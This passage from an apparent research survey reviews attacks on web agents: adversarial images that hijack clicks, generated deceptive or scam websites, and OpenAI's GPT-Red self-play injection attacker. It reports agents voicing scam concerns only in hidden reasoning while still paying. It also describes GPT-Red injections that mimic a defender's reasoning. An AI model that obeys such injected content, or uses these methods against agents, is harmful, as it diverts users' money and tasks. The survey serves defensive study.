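The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. It starts with the unaltered image and calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the chosen action more likely. It moves every value a small step in the direction that does so, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats, often thousands of times. The calculation runs backwards through the whole model, so it needs the model's weights. GPT-Red, whose attacker can also produce images, works from the target's responses instead.

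### WebInject and the monitor problem

*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that they later renamed WebInject. It alters the colours of the entire visible page, so the attacker must own the site or have taken it over. A script repaints the page with the altered colours and leaves the original buttons and links on top, fully transparent but still clickable.

The computer converts a page's colours before they reach the agent's screenshot, using the monitor's colour profile, which describes how that type of monitor should show each colour. The same page therefore gives different screenshots on an Apple and a Dell monitor, and the conversion can spoil a calculated pattern. Gradients also can't pass through the conversion, which blocks the calculation of the pattern. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network for each monitor to imitate the conversion,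 using 16,240 examples, and calculated gradients through the network. They didn't need to own the monitors, since many colour profiles are public.

Screen size causes a second problem. A 24-inch iMac shows 4480 by 2520 pixels and a 15-inch MacBook Air 2880 by 1864, so a pattern made for the first would run off the edge of the second. The researchers confined the pattern to the area that all the target monitors share. Agents also shrink screenshots before passing them to the model, so the researchers replaced this step with a differentiable version.

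The researchers tested WebInject on 212 real pages and 500 generated by GPT-4 Turbo, changing each pixel by at most 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered with exactly the chosen action, normally a click at a random point on the screen. WebInject succeeded in 96.3% to 97.5% of trials on five open models (UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3), the largest of which has 11 billion parameters. Pop-ups with manually written instructions succeeded at most 34.5% of the time. Earlier pixel attacks, which ignored the colour conversion, never succeeded when the researchers built them into a page.

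The reported rates are for single steps on pages that did not change between fitting the pattern and testing it. Although the attack's objective averages over many requests, each pattern was fitted to one page, one request and one action. Rewording the request afterwards made little difference. On one set of generated pages, success against Gemma 3 fell from 98.8% to 95.7%.

It is less certain whether people would notice the changes. Wang and colleagues call a limit of 16/255 stealthy because earlier papers did. The MIRAGE researchers rebuilt WebInject, showed 30 people its pages beside MIRAGE's, and asked which looked malicious. Participants chose WebInject's in 55 of 60 comparisons.

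### Chameleon's changing pages

In WebInject, the attacker controls everything around the altered pixels. Someone who uploads a product photograph to a shopping site doesn't control where it appears or which products are next to it, and both can change between two searches for the same word. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested whether altered images still work under these conditions and found that earlier ones rarely do.

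Their test covers six sites for shopping, social media and music, including Amazon, Bilibili and QQ Music. It uses 1,200 screenshots per site, each with a matching user request. The image's position and the content around it vary across the screenshots. The attack succeeds only if the agent answers with the exact command to open the attacker's web address. The table gives averages over the six sites for two earlier methods and for Chameleon, the researchers' own attack. The first earlier method optimises the image without any page around it. The second, called MIP, uses 12 handmade screenshots with different surroundings.

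| Target model | Image alone | MIP | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

Chameleon's first remedy is to train the image on a very large number of realistic pages. GPT-4o receives the code of a real site and, over several rounds of correction, replaces the products, prices and posts with placeholders while keeping the design. A program then fills the placeholders with items collected from the site, more than 5,000 per site on average, and puts the attacker's image among them. Another model writes a plausible user request for the resulting page. Once the template is made, which takes some work, generating each new page takes almost no effort.

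The second remedy concerns attention, the set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes each word. Zhang and colleagues noticed that attacks failed when the model's attention was spread across the page, and succeeded when it was concentrated on the altered image. They therefore added a term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{\overline{A}_{\text{out}}}{\overline{A}_{\text{in}}}.$$

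The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, is the loss on the chosen action, as in the general formula. $\overline{A}_{\text{in}}$ is the average attention on the parts of the screenshot that contain the image, $\overline{A}_{\text{out}}$ is the average on the rest, and $\lambda$, set to 0.3, is the weight on the ratio. The ratio is 1 if the model attends equally to both and 0.25 if it attends four times as strongly to the image.

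The generated pages contributed more than the attention term. When the researchers replaced them with 100 screenshots collected by hand, average success fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. Without the attention term it fell to 28.0% and 42.6%. However, the test pages used different images and requests but came from the same generator as the training pages, which favours Chameleon over the two earlier methods.

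Zhang and colleagues also ran one complete task on a sandboxed copy of a music site. The agent, running on UI-TARS, was supposed to open the first recommended playlist. It did so when the page contained the original image, but went straight to the attacker's promotional site when that image was replaced with the altered one.

The claim that people won't notice Chameleon's images is doubtful. The attack allows changes of up to 32/255, twice WebInject's limit. Chameleon also tests a defence in which the site adds random noise of up to 8/255 to every uploaded image. On RedNote, a social media site, this reduced the attack's success rate from 60.8% to 11.8% on LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% on OS-Atlas. But the paper rejects the defence because the noise visibly damaged the photographs. If random noise at that level is easy to see, a change four times as large probably is too, unless its pattern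 is much less conspicuous.

Seip and Hein's attack, PRAC, extends the attention idea by dropping the chosen action from the objective and only maximising the share of the model's visual attention that falls on the attacker's product. In their test, an agent chooses among five products in a mock shop, and the attacker's product appears in any of the five positions. The agent chose it about 20% of the time with its original photograph and 83.7% with the altered one, with pixel changes limited to only 8/255. An adapted version of Chameleon reached 24% to 41%.

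Chameleon and PRAC have different goals, which may explain why attention had only a small effect in Chameleon's results. Chameleon is meant to trigger the same command wherever the image appears. In the shop, the correct click depends on the product's position, so there's no single answer to optimise for. When Qwen3-VL replied with only a click, PRAC got its product chosen 80.8% of the time, compared with 32.5% for an attack that targeted the model's output directly.

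### MIRAGE

MIRAGE changes only an area that a site might sell or lend to a third party, such as an advertisement or a merchant's picture. The altered square is about 300 pixels on each side, roughly a tenth of the screenshot.

MIRAGE alters the picture in two ways. The first uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that produces pictures by removing noise in small steps. MIRAGE adds noise to the original picture and has the generator rebuild it, running only the last 30% of the usual steps so that the result still resembles the original. At each step, it adjusts the picture to make the attacker's action more likely. It also rewards departures from the generator's normal path, because the search otherwise tends to settle on a picture that doesn't work. The second adds an ordinary pixel pattern that changes values by up to 16/255, only in the darkest 30% of the area, where people are less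 likely to see it. One image takes about an hour to produce.

The test uses 163 tasks from Mind2Web, which EIA and AdvAgent also used. For each task, Gemini proposed a harmful action that an advertiser might want, such as clicking a button inside the advertisement, and a person checked the proposal. The OpenClaw agent decides in one step, but SeeAct has separate planning and selection steps, and the rates below count a SeeAct case only if both steps produced the result the attacker wanted.

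| Agent and model | Readable text in the same area | WebInject, rebuilt | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, LLaVA-1.6 | 6.0% | 75.4% | 90.4% |
| SeeAct, Llama 3.2 | 8.6% | 18.4% | 70.2% |
| SeeAct, Phi-4 | 3.7% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| SeeAct, Qwen2.5-VL | 16.0% | 41.7% | 95.6% |
| OpenClaw, Qwen2.5-VL | 30.7% | 25.8% | 98.5% |

MIRAGE did better than WebInject while altering a far smaller area, but WebInject's code wasn't available, so the comparison used a rebuilt version that may be weaker than the original. Using MIRAGE's dark-pixel pattern alone, without the generated picture, lowered attack success at SeeAct's first step on LLaVA from 95.7% to 73.6%.

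In the user study, 30 participants made 300 comparisons between MIRAGE and five other attacks. They picked MIRAGE's page as the malicious one in 22 of them, according to the study's table (the text gives eight, which is the count against pop-ups alone). Because MIRAGE was always compared with another attack, usually one with visible text on the page, the result shows that it is less conspicuous than the alternatives, but not that people would take its pictures for normal ones. The researchers accept that the alterations can stand out on a plain, light background.

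MIRAGE optimises each picture for one screenshot and one request, both taken directly from the dataset, but a real advertiser wouldn't know either. The researchers report that success drops when the agent uses a different screen resolution, and they suggest training on resized and cropped screenshots to fix this. They didn't test MIRAGE with different content around the picture, a change that made the attacks before Chameleon fail.

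### WebMirage

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses changing pages. The attack, WebMirage, alters one product picture or profile photograph so that the agent picks that item over similar ones.

They point out a flaw in optimising for a fixed answer. If the agent picks elements by label, the attacker's product might be item 3 on one visit and item 5 on the next, so an image trained to produce "click 3" will often sell someone else's product. WebMirage rearranges the page throughout training and changes the desired answer to match:

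$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\left[-\log P_\theta\left(a^{*}_{k}\mid q_k,\ S_{k,z}(x+\delta)\right)\right].$$

Here $k$ is the position of the attacker's image and $z$ is the set of competing images in the other positions. For each arrangement, the system rebuilds the list of labelled elements, which is part of the model's input $q_k$. The answer $a^*_k$ selects the attacker's item under the new labels.

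A second improvement was to restrict the calculation to the words that determine the click. A model's reply usually contains some reasoning, but the agent's software extracts only the command. Han and colleagues traced how that software processes a reply to identify the words that mattered. This shortened the target from 88 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than ten on average, and raised the success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

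The tests covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a mock shop, using six open models with 4 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers replaced a picture inside their own browser as the page loaded and uploaded nothing to the public sites. With a limit of 16/255, WebMirage succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2% of tasks, depending on the agent. Chameleon, adapted to target a fixed label, succeeded in 16.6% to 18.4%. SeeAct usually went on to complete the purchase or booking, and 86.9% of full tasks ended as the attacker wanted.

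The 91.9% average comes from page arrangements that WebMirage had used in training, though with new requests. On new arrangements, success with SeeAct fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by up to 8.1 points for home services such as babysitting. A harder test, which varied both the competing products and the position of the attacker's image, still produced a success rate of 80.0%. WebMirage therefore works far better on rearranged pages than earlier attacks did.

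Its goal is also easier than Chameleon's. The user has asked to buy something, and the attacker's product is one of several that could suit the request, so the agent only has to choose that product over the others. Chameleon has to make the agent abandon its task and open an unrelated address.

On controlled pages, the attack's average success rate rose from 62.8% when the altered picture covered 2% of the screenshot to 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Allowing larger colour changes also helped. On shopping tasks, the attack succeeded 73.2% of the time with a limit of 8/255, 93.8% with the usual 16/255, and 98.9% when the limit was doubled to 32/255. Han and colleagues print examples of the altered pictures but didn't measure whether people could tell them apart from the originals.

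Random noise worked well against Chameleon but was much less effective here. Adding noise of up to 8/255 to every image reduced the average attack success rate from 91.9% to 81.4%. Doubling the noise reduced it to 45.7%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks to 58.5%. Replacing the simple labels with random strings cut attack success on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. This is weak evidence that the defence works, because the agents could no longer use the labels properly and got only 15.9% of ordinary tasks right.

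### Open models and closed agents

WebInject, Chameleon, PRAC, MIRAGE and WebMirage all need the model's weights to calculate the image. It is reasonable to assume an attacker has them if the agent is built on an open model, since anyone can download the weights. Seip and Hein note that several open models, including Qwen3-VL, have licences that permit commercial use, and that companies adapt them for their own agents. An attacker can't download the weights behind a closed agent such as OpenAI's Operator, so they can only calculate the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

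The table compares success on the model used for the calculation with success on other models. The WebInject figures come from the MIRAGE study's rebuilt version, because Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to try transferring the attack to closed models.

| Attack | Same model | Related open model | Unrelated open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject, rebuilt | 17.2–75.4% | not tested | 1.8–7.4% | 1.6–2.6% |
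| Chameleon | 16.6–50.1% | 14.1% and 19.2% for two pairs on one site | 0% | not tested |
| MIRAGE | 70.2–97.2% | not tested | 8.4–14.6% | 8.4–13.2% |
| WebMirage | 85.4–96.2% | 81.2–93.5% | 4.5–23.8% | not tested |

An image made to attack one model works well on another only if the two share an ancestry, such as an older and a newer version of MiniCPM. This is probably because such models largely share the component that turns an image into numbers, and prepare screenshots in much the same way. The attack pattern depends on those details, which an outsider doesn't know for a closed model. WebMirage's images made the attacker's command more probable on every unrelated model that Han and colleagues tried, but rarely by enough to change where the model clicked.

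Only MIRAGE provides direct results on closed models. Images with a hidden pattern calculated on LLaVA succeeded in 8.4% of tasks against GPT-5.4 and 13.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. When readable text was placed in the same area instead, the better of the two wordings reached 13.5% on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini. An attacker who can't get the weights therefore gains secrecy from the pixel method, but apparently not a higher success rate.

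Closed models can still misread altered images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on recent commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The method alters a picture until several open image encoders, the components that turn pictures into numbers, process it much like a second picture chosen by the attacker. The paper includes examples in which commercial models then describe the second picture instead of the one a person sees. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to find a single pattern that would do this for any picture.

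A false description could mislead an agent that chooses products by their appearance, but this method gives an attacker much less control than WebInject or WebMirage. An attacker can make one product resemble another, but can't easily produce a specific action, because no picture means "click the third button". Jia and colleagues asked the models to describe images and didn't test agents.

Poor transfer also doesn't mean that closed models would resist a pattern made for them. Transfer tests measure how well an attacker can do without the weights, and the open models in these studies looked just as safe until someone computed a pattern on the right model. Developers of closed agents could run the same attacks on their own models because they have the weights. Outsiders can't, so these studies don't show how a closed model would fare if its weights leaked or an attacker found a close enough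 substitute.

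## Whole pages and websites written by a model

Content can mislead an agent without containing an instruction or an altered pixel. A page may state something false, preselect an option the user didn't ask for, or sell a product that will never arrive. The harm comes when the agent does the user's task on that page. To test for this, researchers need complete, believable pages, which language models can now write in large numbers.

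### One unreliable page among the search results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents, which look things up on the web and write an answer but don't operate the sites they find. These agents already encounter poor sources. The researchers collected 8,933 highly ranked Google results, and GPT-4.1 classified 4.3% of them as probable content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. In one real case, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page.

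The SafeSearch system uses two models to create a test. The first, a reasoning model called o4-mini, describes a realistic situation in which a user would ask a harmless question. It then chooses the bad outcome the test should aim for and the kind of website that could cause it. Finally, it writes guidelines for the website and a checklist for recognising the bad outcome in an agent's answer. The second model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows the guidelines to write the website and gives it a current date. The researchers don't explicitly ask for a persuasive site.

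A filter then keeps only the tests in which a baseline agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, produces the bad outcome when the website is among its search results and avoids it when the website is absent. Dong and colleagues repeated the process until they had 60 tests for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection. About 7% of the candidates for harmful advice and prompt injection passed, compared with 31% for advertising. Because every test in the final set works against at least one weak agent, the success rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

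During a test, the agent searches the real web. The system adds the generated website to the end of the first set of results, which normally contains five real pages. It adds only one site per question, and every agent gets the same one. If the agent searches again, it receives only real results and can use them to check the claim. Two models then judge the answer. One uses the checklist to decide whether the bad outcome occurred, and it agreed with human reviewers in over 95% of cases. The other rates how helpful the answer would seem to a user, without checking whether it is true.

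The researchers tested 17 models from 2025 and earlier in three search designs. The first passes the results of a single search to the model. The second lets the model search up to three times. The third, deep research, splits the question into parts and searches in several rounds. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-4.1-mini, which had the highest rate of any model tested.

| Design | All five risks | Prompt injection | Misinformation |
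|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 90.5% | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Up to three searches | 77.8% | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| Deep research | 57.4% | 9.4% | 77.2% |

Deep research stopped most of the injected instructions but much less of the misinformation. Its advantage seems to come largely from searching more. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini search nine times, the attacks' overall success rate fell to 36.7% in the design that normally allows three searches, and to 46.2% in deep research. The choice of model mattered even more. With up to three searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the bad outcome in only 4.6% of trials. GPT-5 never followed an injected instruction in that design, but some of the other risks still affected it.

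Some of the misinformation would be hard for anyone to check. One test question is whether a new migraine drug called "Neurozap" increases the risk of liver damage. The drug appears to be invented, so real search results could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

A user would have little reason to suspect a bad answer, because the average helpfulness score with up to three searches was 92.2 out of 100 when the unreliable site was present and 91.4 when it was absent. Warning the agent about unreliable websites in its prompt made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results first roughly halved the attack's success rate, although it caught only 44.2% of the unreliable sites. The same model often relied on these sites when answering a question, even though it could identify many of them when screening was its only task. Dong and colleagues found that it mostly caught sites that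 were poorly disguised as credible, so more carefully written ones would probably get past it.

### Generating dark patterns

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, use the term for designs that are deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and part of the site itself. This excludes clumsy design, ordinary advertising and phishing. They distinguish six types:

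- Sneaking adds items or costs without asking.
- Urgency relies on countdown timers or claims that stock is running out.
- Misdirection uses visual emphasis or confusing wording to push one option.
- Social proof uses claims about other customers, such as dubious reviews.
- Obstruction makes an option difficult to take, such as cancelling a subscription.
- Forced action presents an unnecessary step, such as opening an account, as a requirement.

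The benchmark by Cuvin and colleagues has 600 generated tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash first wrote ordinary websites for shopping, booking and finding information. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a coding agent, then added a dark pattern for each task, using descriptions and pictures from earlier studies of real websites. Another agent attempted the task to check that it was possible. The system can use that attempt to make the pattern more effective in the next round, but the researchers ran only one round to avoid tailoring the patterns to that agent. People then checked the 1,990 candidates and kept 600. A user can always avoid the pattern and still complete the task. Each task also has a control version of the website without the pattern.

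Another 100 tasks use real websites. A crawler followed links from sites known to contain dark patterns, a model picked out likely pages, and people confirmed the patterns. The researchers saved interactive copies of the sites so that they would stay the same between tests.

Each agent attempted each task ten times. The researchers also recruited 200 people, who did the tasks without being told about the dark patterns. The table shows how often the pattern worked.

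| Agent or group | Generated tasks | Real websites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple framework | 78.5% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple framework | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple framework | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5, simple framework | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Magnitude | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3, browser-use | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

Cuvin and colleagues' summary is that agents were steered in over 70% of tasks, compared with a human average of 31%. The 70% figure holds for the four agents with the simple framework on generated tasks, but not for the other two agents or for most results on real websites. Even so, every agent did much worse overall than people.

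The gap between people and agents varied a lot by type. Social proof influenced people in 17.7% of generated tasks and the four simple agents in 90% on average. Obstruction worked on people in 44% of tasks and on those agents in 97%. But people missed sneaked-in items 54.5% of the time, slightly more often than the agent running on o3 (50.0%). People seem to be much better than agents at discounting claims about what other customers like, but not much better at noticing an unwanted item in the basket.

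### Whether larger models and more reasoning help

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Their clearest example is the open model family Qwen2.5-VL, where the dark patterns' success rate rose from 43.8% with the 3-billion-parameter version (38.5% in the paper's main text) to 73.7% with the 72-billion-parameter version.

That increase doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are easier to deceive, because a model that can't reach the checkout won't buy the extra item even if it is easy to deceive. The smallest model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and in at least 44% of attempts it neither completed the task nor triggered the pattern.

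The results for longer reasoning are harder to explain this way. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit increased from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the patterns' success rate rose from 57.7% to 71.2%, while the task completion rate fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With a limit of 256 tokens, the agent dismissed this as marketing and bought a different one. With the longest limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it, reasoned that the advertised air fryer might be worthwhile and bought that one.

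However, o3's rate rose only from 67.2% at the lowest reasoning effort to 70.2% at the highest, and GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o. More reasoning didn't protect either of the two models tested, and it clearly harmed only one of them. This is too little evidence to conclude that dark patterns generally work better on more capable models.

Explaining dark patterns in the agent's prompt reduced the patterns' success rate by about 12 percentage points. A warning that described the exact type of pattern on the page reduced it by about 29 points, but this assumed a perfect detector. In a separate test, models correctly identified the pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks. One agent noticed that a consent question was a deceptive double negative and worked out what it meant, but still chose the answer that shared the user's data.

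### Deceived or merely stuck

A low success rate for dark patterns may mean that an agent is cautious or just incompetent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more clearly with TrickyArena, a set of four hand-built websites: a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. The sites contain 14 dark patterns that a tester can switch on or off through the page's URL. TrickyArena has far fewer examples than DECEPTICON, but researchers can use it to repeat the same task with no patterns, one pattern or several at once.

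A program checks the log of clicks and typed text against two sets of conditions, one for completing the task and one for falling for the pattern. This gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred when the agents ran on GPT-4o and one pattern was active.

| Agent | Fell for it, finished task | Fell for it, failed task | Avoided it, finished task | Avoided it, failed task |
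|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| browser-use | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

On average, the agents fell for the pattern in 41% of runs. Agent-E and WebArena had the lowest rates, 12% and 15%, but in about two thirds of their runs they avoided the pattern and failed the task. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 such failures by the three weakest agents. The agent deliberately avoided the pattern in only a minority of them, and in most it got stuck at an obstacle or stopped before reaching the part of the site where the pattern would take effect.

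The comparison is fairer if it counts only the runs in which an agent finished its task. Browser-use fell for the pattern in 77% of those runs, Skyvern in 72% and Agent-E in 28%. The remaining gap suggests that incompetence doesn't fully explain Agent-E's lower rate, although Agent-E may have finished mainly the easier tasks.

An agent can also trigger a pattern by accident. Browser-use ignored a political advertisement when it was the only pattern on a news site, but clicked its donation button when three other patterns were active. In the recording, the agent opens several dialogs at once and clicks on things behind them, apparently without a plan. The click was logged as falling for the advertisement, but the agent seems more likely to have been confused than persuaded.

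DECEPTICON uses control pages to check whether agents can do the tasks when no dark pattern is present. The main agents completed at least 98.7% of tasks on these pages, so the tasks were well within their ability. No agent triggered a dark pattern on the control pages, but this was to be expected because the researchers had removed the elements that an agent could have triggered.

### Rebuilding fraudulent websites

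The sites in DECEPTICON and TrickyArena otherwise resemble ordinary businesses. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sites whose whole purpose is fraud. The researchers rebuilt reported scams on their own servers because real scam sites soon disappear and an agent that visited one could send real money to criminals.

The benchmark draws on 88,009 web addresses from anti-scam lists and from reports by victims and authorities. These addresses yielded 7,878 different pages, many recovered from an archive of old websites. Experts labelled 3,416 of the pages by type of fraud. The finished benchmark has 363 scam sites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment platforms and job offers.

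Most of the saved copies of real scam sites lacked later pages, such as the checkout. A coding assistant wrote the missing pages, an image model supplied missing pictures, and people reviewed the code and tested each site. In SafeSearch and DECEPTICON, by contrast, models wrote complete pages from scratch.

Many frauds become apparent only after the victim has paid and nothing arrives. An agent can't detect what a page doesn't show, so Wu and colleagues made sure that every site displayed a relevant warning sign before the decisive step. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit, payable to a private individual, and states that the deposit won't count towards the rent. About half of the original sites already showed at least part of such a sign, and the researchers added one to the others. The warning signs make it easier to judge the agents fairly, but they probably also make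 the scams easier to spot than many real ones.

An agent counts as deceived if the website's log records it taking the decisive step, whatever it tells the user afterwards. If the agent stops and warns the user, a model judge records a detection. All other runs count as failures. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to find out whether agents avoid scams simply because they can't or won't complete a purchase.

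### What the agents gave away

All six models ran in the same framework, which gave them a screenshot, the page's address and a list of elements. Each model had one attempt per task. Several, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, are the cheaper models in their families, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

| Model | Deceived | Stopped and warned the user | Completed legitimate tasks | Identified the scam when asked |
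|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% |

The models completed nearly all the legitimate tasks, so their low deception rates mostly reflect caution. GPT-5.6 Luna is a partial exception, because another 10% of its runs on scam sites ended without either the fraudulent step or a warning, mostly because of its limitations.

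The simulated losses were mainly money. Agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. On one site, five of the six models put $200 into an investment plan that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days. No agent submitted a password or recovery phrase that the user had included in the request. LoginTrap's fake login pages collected personal data far more often, but their text had been refined to make logging in seem necessary, and they were tested mostly on older models.

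In 220 of the 492 runs that ended in deception, the agent had already named a specific risk. In 164 of these, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its replies. The agents most often justified going ahead by citing the user's request. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay any fee below it, while others read the same request as ruling out charges the user hadn't mentioned.

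When Wu and colleagues asked the models directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. This suggests that the models rarely failed for lack of knowledge. But the question itself invites suspicion, so the result doesn't prove that they had recognised the fraud during the task.

The detection rates are probably somewhat too high. In 817 of the 1,700 runs that count as detections, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence appeared on the screen. It may have recognised a real sign of fraud earlier, or it may just have reacted to the general look of a rebuilt site. If the agent has to name a specific sign of fraud for a run to count as a detection, the rates fall to between 58% and 80%. About half of the sites deceived none of the models, while the hardest fifth accounted for 67% of the deceptions. Those hardest sites looked like ordinary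 shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. The study didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether agents are easier to defraud than their users.

### Content with no instruction to find

Defences against injections, such as SnapGuard and DeAction, mostly check for instructions that conflict with the user's. When a user has asked an agent to pay the deposit on a flat, paying it on a fraudulent site looks like part of the task. Training a model to treat page text as information instead of instructions wouldn't solve this either, because prices, reviews and medical claims are information, and the agent has to rely on some of that information to do its job.

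The SafeSearch results fit this explanation, since deep research made GPT-4.1-mini much better at resisting injected instructions than at resisting false claims. The evidence is indirect, however, because SafeSearch, DECEPTICON, TrickyArena and ScamWorld tested warnings and detectors designed for their own kinds of content, not tools such as SnapGuard.

Warnings worked far better in ScamWorld than in the other studies. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites might be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this lowered the deception rate by 24 percentage points overall and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by only 3 points. In TrickyArena, agents still fell for dark patterns in 43% of runs when the prompt explained how to avoid the particular pattern on the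 site.

One likely reason for the difference is that ScamWorld used newer models, which could already identify nearly all the scams when asked. Its sites also always displayed a warning sign that an agent could find if it looked. A similar warning would be less useful against a false claim that nothing else on the web contradicts. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no net effect, preventing 77 deceptions but causing 61 new ones.

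Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should check the terms of a transaction before the final step, though they haven't yet tested the idea. The check could catch an unexpected fee, a hidden subscription or a payment to a private account, but not a shop that offers the right product on normal terms and never sends it.

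## Training attackers and defenders against each other

A developer can train an agent to ignore a collection of injections, but the agent may learn to recognise only those injections. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) cites StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences that train models on fixed injections. Attackers got past both by optimising their text against the trained models.

After training on fixed attacks, the smaller version of the detector WARD caught at least 99% of the injections in five test sets. But an attacker model that had ten tries at writing an injection for each page got past the detector in 28.75% of cases, according to Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*.

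Self-play tries to avoid this by training an attacker alongside the defender. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack no longer earns a reward, so the attacker has to find another and the defender's training examples keep changing. In AdvAgent, by contrast, Xu and colleagues trained only the attacker and left the agent unchanged.

### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is the largest published example. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its opponents included OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

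Wallace and colleagues built most of the training tasks from ordinary ones that OpenAI already used, such as answering a question from the web or fixing a program. The system pauses the defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red edit something the defender is about to read. Each round has seven steps:

1. The system chooses a task and a defender model.
2. It chooses an insertion region, usually the result of a tool call, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red normally sees the user's latest message and the original content of the region.
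3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and submits one final attack.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules, which may limit its length or require the format that the tool normally returns. An attack that breaks the rules gets a reward of zero.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
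7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites, because the defender is also rewarded for finishing the task. Otherwise, it could easily win by refusing everything or by stopping as soon as it saw something suspicious.

Trial queries make the attacker stronger even without training. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues let an untrained attacker model query the defender a fixed number of times. The attacker succeeded more often when it revised one attack after each result than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

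They also compared three ways of supplying attacks to a defender in training: an untrained attacker model, the same kind of model with trial queries, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust with the self-play attacker. This is the most direct evidence that training the attacker helps, but the test used direct prompt injections, which arrive in a chat message instead of in content the agent finds.

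GPT-Red's attacks became more complex during training. At first, it simply told the defender to disregard its instructions. Later, it imitated the notes a reasoning model writes to itself while working, so that the defender treated GPT-Red's claims as its own earlier conclusions. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, compares this to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked it. Another research group independently discovered the technique at about the same time.

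### Web text and screenshots

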